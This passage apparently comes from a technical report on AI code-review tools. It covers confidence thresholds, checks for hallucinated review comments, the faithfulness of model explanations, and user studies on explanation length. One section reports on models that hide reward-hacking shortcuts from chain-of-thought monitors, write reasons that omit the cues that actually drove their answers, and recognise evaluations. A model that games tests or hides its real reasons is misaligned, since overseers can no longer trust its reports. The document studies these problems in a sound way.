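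Platt scaling leaves the ranking of comments by confidence unchanged. Whether that is a failure of recalibration depends on how a team uses the scores. A team gains nothing if it always shows the ten most confident comments, but it can gain a lot if it shows every comment above a fixed probability, since recalibration changes which comments pass.

### When a comment is worth showing

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let b be the time a developer saves when a comment is right, after subtracting the time spent reading it, and let c be the time lost when it is wrong. If the comment is right with probability p, showing it gains pb − (1 − p)c on average, and hiding it gains nothing. Showing it is worthwhile when:

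pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (b + c)

If a false alarm wastes 3 minutes and a true finding saves 12, the threshold is 3 / 15, or 0.2. At that probability, five comments contain one true finding that saves 12 minutes and four false alarms that waste 12. A tool can therefore be wrong more often than right and still save time. The rule treats each comment separately, but developers who see many false alarms may start to skim, which reduces the value of the true findings and raises the threshold. Release gates need a separate calculation because outages are much rarer than mistaken comments and do much more damage.

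Miscalibration does harm only when it puts a comment on the wrong side of the threshold. The reviewer in the first example gave confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, when the true figures were 0.70 and 0.60. All of these are above the threshold of 0.2, so the team should show all 100 comments whichever scores it uses.

Now suppose a wrong comment leads the developer to spend 36 minutes rewriting working code. The threshold rises to 0.75. With the raw scores, the tool would show the 60 comments scored 0.9, and each would lose the developer 0.3 × 36 − 0.7 × 12 = 2.4 minutes on average, or 144 minutes in total. With the recalibrated scores, it would correctly hide them. If a wrong comment wastes 24 minutes instead, the threshold is 0.67. With the recalibrated scores, the tool would then show those 60 comments and save 72 minutes, while with a constant score of 0.66 it would hide every comment and save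 nothing. Two tools with an ECE of zero can therefore differ in value, so the team should check calibration near its own threshold before checking the average over the whole scale.

A threshold for showing comments can stop working when the kind of code changes. Suppose a team fits its calibrator on a project where half of the AI's comments are right, then moves to one where only a tenth are. If the raw scores of right and wrong comments are each distributed as before, the odds that a comment with a given score is right fall by a factor of nine. A comment with a confidence of 0.5 is then right only 10% of the time, and showing it loses 1.5 minutes on average under the original time assumptions. The team would have to raise its threshold on the old scale from 0.2 to 0.69, or refit the calibrator.

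The security results show how large such an error can be. In the tests on existing projects, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's patches were insecure and had a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so at most 17% of the patches with that much confidence were secure. If a bad patch wasted 3 minutes and a good one saved 12, the threshold would be 0.2, and even these patches would be secure too rarely to meet it. A missed vulnerability usually does far more harm than wasting 3 minutes, so the real threshold should be much higher.

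A team can watch for these changes by checking a sample of recent comments near the threshold. With 100 comments that are right about 20% of the time, the standard error is 4 percentage points, small enough to notice a serious shift. The sample should include some comments that the tool has hidden. Developers will complain about false alarms if the scores are too high, but if the scores are too low, they can't report the correct comments they never saw.

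## Tests of whether a written reason is true and is the model's own

A developer can learn from a calibrated score how often similar comments are right, but needs a written reason to know what to check. That reason may be false, or it may be true of the code but unrelated to why the model made its recommendation.

Suppose an AI reviewer rejects a change that shortens a timeout and adds a retry. It comments that the retry has no delay between attempts, so a struggling server would get a burst of repeated requests. The developer confirms that the delay is missing and adds one, but the reviewer keeps rejecting the change with new objections. When somebody deletes the word "hotfix" from the description, the reviewer accepts even the original version. Its first comment was true, but the word "hotfix" had caused the rejection.

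Now suppose the model objects in its comment that a timeout of 3,000 seconds would leave users waiting for 50 minutes. The value is in milliseconds, so the comment is false. When the developer adds "ms" to the setting's name, the model drops the objection and no longer rejects the change. The misreading was therefore the model's actual reason, and because it was in the comment, the developer could see at once that the rejection was a mistake.

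Comparing a comment with the code tests whether the comment is true, but not whether it gives the model's actual reason. Testing that requires changing the input and running the model again.

### Checking comments against the change

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic check of the first kind, which the researchers built at the software company Atlassian. A second language model compares each AI review comment with the code change and scores it from 0, if the change supports every claim, to 4, if it supports none of them or contradicts them. The researchers count a comment as hallucinated if it makes even one claim that the change doesn't fully support.

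In one example, a change replaced a request for a user's record with one that lets the program keep running while it waits. The AI reviewer warned of SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input, although the change contained no database query. HalluJudge would flag this warning as unsupported, but it could still be true of the program if the code that fetches the record builds its query unsafely in another file. The change alone doesn't show whether it does.

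To measure accuracy, the researchers ran Atlassian's automated reviewer with three language models on 97 code changes from 14 internal projects. Two researchers independently labelled the resulting 143 comments, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 32 of the comments (22%) were hallucinated.

The best version of HalluJudge prompted Gemini 3 to look for evidence that the comment fitted the change, then for evidence that it didn't, and to match each claim to lines of code. Its precision (the share of flagged comments that were hallucinated), recall (the share of hallucinated comments it flagged) and F1 score (which combines the two) were all 0.85. A plain prompt had an F1 of 0.82 and cost about $0.009 per comment, compared with $0.014 for the best version. Atlassian's reviewer writes more than 40,000 comments a month, so checking them with the plain prompt would cost about $360.

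The figures are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments, since a recall of 0.85 isn't possible on the 32 hallucinated comments alone. Flagging 27 of them would give 0.84 and flagging 28 would give 0.88. HalluJudge may well catch fewer than 85% of hallucinated comments, because sound comments are more common and usually easier to classify.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge's judgments with developers' reactions. Of 2,000 comments from three months of normal use, 557 had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 370 of those (66%) had a thumbs-up. Among the comments that HalluJudge passed, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, depending on the version. A filter that passed comments at random would score about 66%, but the researchers describe HalluJudge's result as good alignment with developers' preferences.

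| Version of HalluJudge | F1 on labelled comments | Liked comments passed | Disliked comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, detailed prompt | 0.85 | 65% | 63% |
| Gemini 3, plain prompt | 0.82 | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, detailed prompt | 0.76 | 54% | 42% |

The version that did best on the labelled comments barely distinguished comments that developers liked from those they disliked. The GPT-5.1 version distinguished them better, but would have withheld nearly half of the liked comments.

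Reactions are a poor measure of truth because developers may dislike a true comment about something trivial or give a thumbs-up to be polite. The weak match doesn't refute the results on labelled comments, but there is little evidence that developers would prefer the comments that remain after filtering.

HalluJudge's explanations sometimes go beyond what it can check. In one case, the AI reviewer had advised a developer to call isPresent(), a method of Java's Optional type, on the value of a web request header. The change called length() on the same value, which would be impossible if the value were an Optional, and HalluJudge correctly cited this as evidence against the advice. It also suggested that the reviewer had confused the header's type with that of the surrounding function, which did return an Optional. This is a plausible guess, but testing it would require changing the function's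 return type and running the reviewer again to see whether the bad advice disappeared.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reason

In the main test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that favours a particular answer. They select the cases where the answer switched to match the cue and count how many of the written reasons mention the cue.

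For code review, researchers could take 200 changes that a model had rejected and add "a senior engineer has already approved this" to each description. Suppose the model then accepts 40 of them and mentions the approval in 10 of its 40 reasons, or 25%. Its answers also vary from run to run, so the researchers should rerun the original prompts. If it accepts 8 of the 200 without the added sentence, then about 8 of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the approval, and the better estimate is 10 out of 32, or 31%.

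Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's step-by-step explanation can mislead. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, cite that work and two later studies as evidence that models' explanations tend to be more plausible than faithful.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, reports that when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the cues.

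Leaving out a cue is a lesser fault than inventing a justification, and the mention test may count too many reasons as unfaithful. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a cue can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test. In the code review example, the senior engineer's approval might lead the model to look harder for merits, find that the retry stops after three attempts, and accept the change on that basis. The model's reason would correctly report what it found but omit the approval that prompted the search.

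Researchers can instead alter something the reason does mention. If the comment objects to a missing delay, they can add the delay and see whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict shows that the objection mattered, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret because the model may have had two objections, each enough for a rejection.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated reasons with SHAP values, the input shares described earlier. The researchers had three small open models estimate from 21 facts whether a borrower would repay a loan, and label each fact as helping, hurting or making no difference. The labels often differed from the SHAP values. The researchers asked about each fact without showing the model a particular loan, so some of the mismatch may come from comparing a general opinion with a specific prediction.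 The comparison also takes a lot of computation, since the SHAP values for one loan took about 440 runs of the model.

Exame also describes a more recent test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the log of actions, and 51% when it also had the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of logs or explain the difference, and in other published tests the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. Still, the result is a warning to any team that has one model approve another's code after reading its justification.

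Tests may also misrepresent everyday use if models recognise them. In a November 2026 study of six models, OpenAI found that the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. A model might explain itself differently in an obvious test than in an ordinary review, and the direction of the difference is hard to predict.

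Most of these studies examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but a developer usually sees only the finished comment. Models can control the finished text much more easily than the reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which models had to follow instructions such as avoiding a particular word. Across more than 13 models, they succeeded in 0.1% to 36.1% of cases when the instruction applied to the reasoning, and in 37.8% to 69.3% when it applied to the final output. A review comment is therefore probably weaker evidence of the model's actual reasons than the reasoning written before it, although no study here has compared the two in code review.

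### What happened when training penalised the reasons

Training can make written reasons less faithful. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly, and models sometimes get high scores by taking shortcuts, such as making a test pass without fixing the bug. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned that penalising models for discussing shortcuts in their written reasoning doesn't prevent most of the shortcuts and can teach the models to stop mentioning them.

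Google later estimated how training affects a model's working by analysing an existing run in which the grader could see that working. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the analysis. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

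If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number never mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also did a comparable run with the working hidden from the grader. The words associated with shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that direct pressure on the working caused the fall in the first run. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

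Even if training never penalises a model's working directly, the working may still become less informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments that penalised a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output. The model then stopped mentioning it in its working too. A code review tool's comments are final output, and a company might reasonably train the tool on developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. If developers dislike comments that admit to a guess, this training could teach the tool to keep guessing without admitting it.

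A reason that mentions a shortcut is still good evidence of one, but a reader can now infer something different from a reason that doesn't. Suppose 10% of an AI agent's code changes contain a shortcut, and the agent never mentions one that it didn't take. The table shows the chance that a change contains a shortcut when the reason doesn't mention any.

| Share of shortcuts that go unmentioned | Chance of a shortcut before reading | Chance after reading a reason with no mention |
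|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (start of Google's run) | 10% | 1.2% |
| 36.4% (end of Google's run) | 10% | 3.9% |
| 75% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate for planted cues) | 10% | 7.7% |

Reading the reason is a useful check at the first rate but almost useless at the last. A team rarely knows its own tool's rate, which can change whenever the vendor retrains the model, even if the comments read just as well as before.

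### Letting a small model make the final judgment

One way around the problem is to have a separate model give the verdict. In Nguyen and Ghose's design, the language model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a small model of boosted decision trees, trained on examples that people have scored, combines the answers into a score. SHAP values for decision trees can be computed exactly, so the explanation of this last step doesn't depend on anything the language model writes about itself.

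For code review, a team might ask two questions: does the change call another service (A), and is the failure path untested (B)? Let each be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose the small model has learned:

risk = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.3AB

If both answers are yes, the risk is 0.7. A's SHAP share is 0.35 and B's is 0.25, relative to a change where both answers are no. A developer who adds a test for the failure path can also calculate that the risk will fall to 0.3.

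Nguyen and Ghose tested the design on document summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They used four language models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement between two models was 0.84 with ordinary prompts and 0.96 with the checklist and the small model.

The design also came closer to the human ratings than ordinary prompts did on all four qualities. High agreement alone would prove little, since models that gave every summary the same score would agree perfectly. The small model was necessary for this closer match to human ratings, because counting the share of yes answers was less accurate than an ordinary prompt when judging coherence. Nguyen and Ghose have tested the pipeline only on this one data set, and nobody has shown that it works as well for code, where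 one wrong answer about one line may matter more than all the others.

The SHAP values don't explain why the language model gave each checklist answer. Suppose the failure path is untested, but the description says "fully tested" and this leads the language model to answer no to question B, lowering the risk from 0.7 to 0.3. The SHAP values will correctly attribute to question A the 0.2 by which the risk still exceeds the reference, but they won't show that a phrase in the description changed the answer to question B. The language model also receives the whole checklist at once, so it could form an overall impression of the change and answer the questions to match.

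These errors are easier to find than an error in a long written reason. A developer or a coverage tool can check whether a test covers the failure path, and researchers can plant cues and see which answers change. However, the checklist can only count problems that somebody thought to ask about. If no question covers retries, a dangerous retry can't raise the score directly.

### Whether the reason has to be the model's own

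A developer might reply that none of this matters if the comment is true. The missing delay is a fault whether or not it led the model to reject the change, and the developer can confirm it by reading the code. Human reviewers don't always know why code first looked wrong to them either, and their colleagues still judge the comment by whether the code has the fault.

This reply is right about comments that point out a specific fault. Checking such a comment against the code takes less work than testing its faithfulness, and it shows whether the fault is real, which is what the developer cares about. For these comments, a team should probably focus on checks like HalluJudge's and on tests that reproduce the fault.

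The reply is much weaker when the model accepts a change, because no list of true merits is enough to show that a change is safe, whereas one true and serious objection can be enough to reject it. A model could accept the timeout change because the description mentions a senior engineer's approval, then write that the retry has a limit, the names are clear and the tests pass. A check against the code would confirm each statement, but the reader still would not know whether the model had looked for the missing delay.

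Faithfulness also matters to a developer trying to get a change past a gate and to whoever maintains the tool. In the "hotfix" example, the developer fixed a real fault in the code but still couldn't get the change accepted. A maintainer who read only the comments would have concluded that the model was strict about retries and might have rewritten its instructions about them. The tool's own fault would have remained until someone varied the descriptions.

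When a model recommends accepting a change, a record of what it checked is more useful than a paragraph of praise. A completed checklist provides that record if each answer lists the lines it is based on, so that a reviewer can verify a few answers before the change is deployed.

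## Controlled experiments on how much explanation developers need

A record of what a model checked helps reviewers only if they read it, and reading it leaves them less time for the code. In controlled experiments, researchers give people similar advice with different explanations and compare the decisions those people make. Most of the experiments below had 20 to 44 participants, enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

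### Three levels of explanation for the same advice

Gao and colleagues, mainly at the Technical University of Munich, ran the experiment closest to ordinary code review. They recruited 34 participants online, 16 of whom said they worked as some kind of developer. Each participant reviewed nine real changes to an open-source collection of Python algorithms, all with fewer than 55 changed lines. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change, and the participant then made a decision and typed a reason for it.

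For three of the changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they saw a moderate explanation, which was a panel of five to ten comments beside the code, averaging 320 words in total. The full explanation kept this panel and highlighted parts of the code. Hovering over a highlight opened a longer account of why the model had made the comment and how it affected the verdict. These accounts added an average of 473 words per change. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each set of three changes.

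| | No explanation | Moderate | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.67% | 89.22% | 77.45% |
| Decisions that agreed (of 102) | 68 | 91 | 79 |
| Average time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

Trust and agreement differed significantly across the three levels of explanation, but time did not. Comparing the levels in pairs gives three chances of a false positive, so Gao and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each pair. Only two differences were significant after the correction: people trusted the AI more with a full explanation than with none, and agreed with it more often with a moderate explanation than with none. Full and moderate explanations did not differ significantly in trust (corrected p = 0.28) or agreement (corrected p = 0.063), so the experiment doesn't establish that a moderate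 explanation works best, even for agreement.

The rise in trust is a little worrying because the advice was equally accurate at every level of detail. More text made the system seem more reliable, and one of the questions with a significant difference was whether people could count on it to be correct all the time.

The reasons participants typed suggest why their trust might not match their agreement with the AI. They mentioned the AI's recommendation in 11 reasons with a full explanation, 9 with a moderate one and none without an explanation. Participants expressed doubt about the AI's argument only when they had a full explanation. One found the argument plausible but thought it contradicted the verdict, and accepted a change that the AI recommended rejecting. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives people more to object to. That would be valuable when the AI is wrong, but the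 AI was never wrong in this experiment.

### Why agreement could not measure judgment

For all nine changes, the AI's recommendation matched what the open-source project had actually decided, so agreement and accuracy were the same number.

A simple model shows how much this hides. Suppose participants follow the AI without thinking in a share f of their decisions, and otherwise judge for themselves and are right with probability q. Then:

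accuracy when the AI is right = f + (1 − f)q

accuracy when the AI is wrong = (1 − f)q

The experiment can't distinguish an explanation that greatly improves people's judgment from one that makes them follow the AI blindly. Without an explanation, participants matched the project's decision two-thirds of the time. If the moderate explanation left the accuracy of their own judgment, q, at 2/3 but persuaded them to follow the AI blindly in two-thirds of cases, agreement would be 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 89%. Agreement would also be 89% if the explanation ended blind agreement and raised q to 0.89. But if the AI's advice were wrong, participants would be right 22% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second.

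The full explanation also differed from the moderate one in format, with highlights in the code and longer text that appeared only when someone hovered over them. Few participants can have read all of that text. Reading it and the panel would take 198 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, but participants spent an average of 166 seconds on the whole task, including reading the code and typing a reason. The experiment therefore compared a panel alone with a panel plus highlights and optional text.

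A programming error made the task assignment uneven, so some sets of changes appeared more often with some levels of explanation than with others. With only nine changes, part of the difference could come from the changes themselves. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might write fewer or better comments. The finding most likely to carry over is that a verdict influences people more when it comes with an explanation.

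### Static-analysis warnings and the complaint about length

Static-analysis tools tend to describe security problems in a few technical words. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, a plugin that uses a language model to explain these warnings. The static-analysis tool alone still determines what counts as a vulnerability.

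In a first study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether warnings were real. They used both an early version of SAFE and Qodana, an existing tool with ordinary warning messages. Participants clearly preferred SAFE's explanations, rating them 4.24 out of 6 on average against 3.45 for Qodana, but their judgments were no better. The ten people who started with SAFE were right 52% of the time with it and 56% with Qodana. The other ten were right 30% of the time with SAFE and 24% with Qodana. Neither difference was significant.

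Participants found the explanations too long. They wanted a direct statement of whether there was a vulnerability, with the cause and the fix available on request. The fixed format also required every explanation to describe a vulnerability, so the model sometimes explained a false alarm as if it were real.

The researchers shortened the text and showed it to 19 people from industry and research at a workshop. The participants still found it too long, and asked for a very short summary and for markers showing which part of the text answered which question. Johnson and colleagues concluded that conciseness depends on structure as well as length.

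Their redesign opens with a one-sentence summary, followed by short sections on what is wrong, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. A longer discussion stays hidden until the developer opens it. For warnings about unsafe data, the plugin lists each step the data takes through the program, with a link to the line and a short explanation. The model must also read the project's code and the rule behind the warning before it writes the explanation.

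In the main experiment, 24 participants used the old and new versions on different sets of five warnings, with 15 minutes for each set.

| Measure | Old version | New version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Typical time per warning | 5.1 min | 4.7 min | 0.21 |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

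Only the usability result is statistically significant. According to the abstract, the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the new version, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Trust in the assessment rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale.

About half the warnings were real, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Participants did little better than that with either version when "unsure" counted as wrong. Without the unsure answers, accuracy was 56% and 63%. Participants reached only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, or two to three warnings per person per version. With so few decisions, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement in accuracy.

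The new version also changed the layout, the content and the way the model gathered evidence, so readers can't tell from the results whether putting the short text first helped. Usage logs show more directly what people wanted to read. Of the 16 participants with logs for the new version, 12 opened the short notes explaining individual steps, which were attached to particular lines, and 6 opened the longer discussion. They opened the notes 134 times and the discussion 12 times, but these totals aren't directly comparable because there were more notes than discussions to open.

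In interviews, several participants said that these links gave them more confidence, but two said that annotations in the code made the work easier without making the assessment more believable. Participants mostly based their trust on their own reading of the code. This may be better than higher trust in the tool, since people who can get to the evidence quickly don't have to take the tool's assessment on faith.

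### Highlighting code that may need a change

A highlight is the shortest explanation a tool can give. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of highlights with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three pieces of faulty Python code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

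To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code. They marked every token that at least four out of six people had changed. They set the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same number of characters across the three tasks.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 min) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
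| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were marked than when low-probability tokens were marked (p = 0.003), but only marginally faster than with no highlights (p = 0.066). They also added fewer characters with likely edits marked than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Marking low-probability tokens had no clear benefit on any measure.

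The low-probability highlights often fell on new variable names and the beginnings of statements, where Codex had several acceptable choices. In one task, they marked ordinary words such as "if" and "return" but not the one character that was wrong. One programmer ignored the highlights because so many were irrelevant.

The likely-edit highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, so they were almost an answer key. A real tool has to predict edits to new code, as Gros and Devanbu's probes do, and those probes lost most of their advantage on realistic projects. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit for such highlighting than to what developers should expect. It is also an early result, since Codex produced the code in 2022 and 16 of the participants had never used an AI completion tool.

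Highlights did change what people edited. Programmers changed 65% of the likely-edit tokens when the tool highlighted them, compared with about 47% when it didn't. A highlight could also encourage people to stop after editing the marked token. In one task, deleting the only highlighted character was enough to pass the tests but left the program wrong in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight made this mistake, a similar share to those who didn't see it, but they submitted their code sooner. The numbers are too small to show that the highlight made them submit sooner. Still, a tool that marks doubtful lines should avoid implying that the unmarked lines are correct.

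### Matching each requirement to its lines

*XSearch* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested highlights that also showed what each piece of code was for. Its search tool splits a request into separate requirements and links each to the lines that seem to meet it. Twenty participants, mostly students and research staff, each did 20 searches, trying to choose the right function from five candidates. Ten saw only the code, and ten also saw the links.

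One search was for a function that merges two dictionaries (tables of names and values) and overwrites existing entries. A wrong candidate merged the dictionaries but kept the old entries. The links drew attention to the missing step, while people who didn't see the links tended to choose code that shared words with the request.

Participants with the links chose correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others (p = 0.030). They also took 38% less time, about 89 seconds per search instead of 143 (p = 0.019). This is stronger evidence of better decisions than Gao and colleagues could provide, because every search included four plausible wrong answers.

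Liu and colleagues say they matched the two groups by background, but their averages for each experience level don't fit this. The averages are possible only if the group without links had six novices, one intermediate programmer and three experts, and the group with links had four, one and five. If the group with links had the same mix as the other group, its results would be about 79% and 95 seconds, so the imbalance explains little of the overall gain. But the largest improvement in the paper, from 45% to 85% for intermediate programmers, is based on only one person in each group.

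An older code review experiment suggests the same. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises a study by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 practitioners and students reviewed code using a tool that analysed the effects of each change. They worked quickly and found more bugs with it. Both tools show how the code behaves without giving reasons to accept it.

### Explaining a coding agent's failure

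A long explanation may be worth reading when the alternative is an even longer log. When a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code in repeated steps) fails, its log can run to hundreds of lines. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared three ways of presenting such a failure: the raw log, the log with an explanation from a chatbot of the participant's choice, and a structured report with a diagram of the agent's steps, a written explanation of the cause and recommended fixes. Ten developers and ten people in other roles, such as product management and design, each saw one failure in each form.

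| | Raw log | Chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: time to understand | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Developers: accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of proposed fix (out of 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others: time to understand | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |
| Others: accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of proposed fix (out of 5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

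These effects are very large, and the comparison with the chatbot suggests that the way an explanation is organised matters, as well as whether there is one. Eighteen of the 20 participants praised the diagrams without being asked about them. But the report also recommended fixes, so a participant could get a high mark for a proposed fix by repeating one from the report. The experiment doesn't show how people would have done if the report had identified the wrong cause.

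The paper's abstract reports 73% higher accuracy in proposing fixes, but the ratings in its table rise by 65% for developers and 171% for the others. This mismatch casts some doubt on the size of the improvement, though probably not on the basic finding that people understand a summary faster than a raw log. A reviewer with a 30-line code change has much less to gain from an explanation, because reading the change may take no longer than reading the explanation.

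### Short explanations and confidence on a very small screen

In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) studied explanations where space is extremely limited, though not with code. They asked 44 people to watch short videos of everyday activities and imagine taking part. A simulated smartwatch then recommended an action on a digital device, such as searching for a cooking video, and the person accepted or dismissed the recommendation. Each person saw ten recommendations without an explanation, ten with ordinary sentences and ten with a structured explanation that gave only the person's goal, activity, object and location. For the last ten, the structured explanation appeared automatically only when the system's confidence was low. Otherwise, the person had to press a button to see it.

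Explanations written in full sentences delayed people's decisions most. Structured explanations that were always visible added less than half as much time, and people found them less effort to read. But people tended to be less satisfied with them, and said in interviews that they missed the detail and natural wording of the sentences. Both kinds raised trust by a similar amount when always visible.

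The always-visible structured version also raised acceptance by about 7 percentage points compared with no explanation. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because the overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether participants accepted more good recommendations or more bad ones. The researchers had deliberately made half of the recommendations low-confidence, and people who checked a sample had rated such recommendations as much less likely to be right.

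People were less satisfied with the AI when the explanation was matched to the system's confidence than when the structured explanation was always visible, and 30 of the 44 complained about the extra effort of using the interface. Acceptance was about 6 points lower than with always-visible explanations, which could be good or bad for the same reason. A developer at a desk has a larger screen and more time, so the preference for always-visible text may not carry over to code review. But the complaint about an extra click probably does, at least for information that people need every time.

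### Complex code and mistaken acceptance

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026) measured overreliance as how often people accepted wrong advice. It had 385 participants, far more than the experiments above. Each participant reviewed a code change that included a suggested revision of the kind that review platforms let people accept with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was labeled as a human's or an AI's, and whether it was correct.

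People accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions or on the effect of complexity. Singh and colleagues recommend that review tools point out complex code and encourage people to examine suggestions there more carefully. Their experiment supports giving people help with complex code, but it did not vary the explanation, so it does not show what help would work.

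The label's lack of effect is surprising because 64.9% of reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. People may distrust AI code in general but still accept a particular revision that looks sensible. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) describes a related experiment in which each participant rated four pieces of code. Random labels gave the author's job title as "Level 1" or "Principal" and stated whether the author had used AI. The job title biased the ratings, but the AI label did not.

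*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a laboratory experiment by Tang and colleagues in which telling people that code came from an AI led them to search and verify more, but also increased their workload. This is compatible with the results of Singh and colleagues, because extra checking doesn't always change the final decision. A team that adds an AI label to catch more mistakes should measure how many mistakes people catch, not just how long they spend checking.

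### When an explanation reduces overreliance

An explanation helps people reject wrong advice if it makes the advice easier to check, but not if it only makes the advice more persuasive. Most explanations probably make advice both easier to check and more persuasive to some degree.

This would account for much of the pattern in the experiments. The links in XSearch let people compare each requirement with particular lines, in wrong candidates as well as the right one, and people chose better and faster. The comments in the Munich experiment supported a single verdict, and checking all five to ten of them could take longer than forming an opinion of a short change. They increased agreement, but nobody knows whether they improved judgment. Early SAFE explanations sometimes presented a false alarm as real, and people liked them but judged the warnings no better.

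Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting errors in handwriting recognition slowed people down but reduced their error rate. In another study they cite, programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, and were more confident in it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), 173 programmers tried a problem alone and then received an AI solution with or without comments. The comments significantly affected how much of the solution they adopted, regardless of their expertise. The researchers measured adoption by similarity to the AI's code, so the result doesn't show whether adopting it was wise.

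Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, cite research in which students completed complex software tasks faster with an AI assistant but understood the code no better. A reviewer who approves a change quickly without understanding it may be unable to help when it fails after release.

More persuasive advice can also improve accuracy while making outcomes worse. Suppose an AI suggests 100 edits, of which 80 are good. Developers accept 80% of the good edits and 40% of the bad ones without an explanation, and 90% and 50% with one.

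| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Bad edits accepted (of 20) | 8 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 82 |
| Total cost if a bad acceptance costs 10 and a needless rejection costs 1 | 96 | 108 |

The explanation raises both accuracy and overreliance. If bad edits cause only a little rework, the team benefits, but if they cause outages, the team may be better off without the explanation. An experiment should therefore report acceptance rates for good and bad advice separately, so that each team can weigh the benefit of accepting good advice against the harm that bad advice would do in its own work.

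### Three ways to control the amount of detail

Designers can show a short explanation first and more on request, attach reasons to particular lines, or give more detail when the risk is higher. The experiments have tested parts of each approach, but have rarely tested those parts separately.

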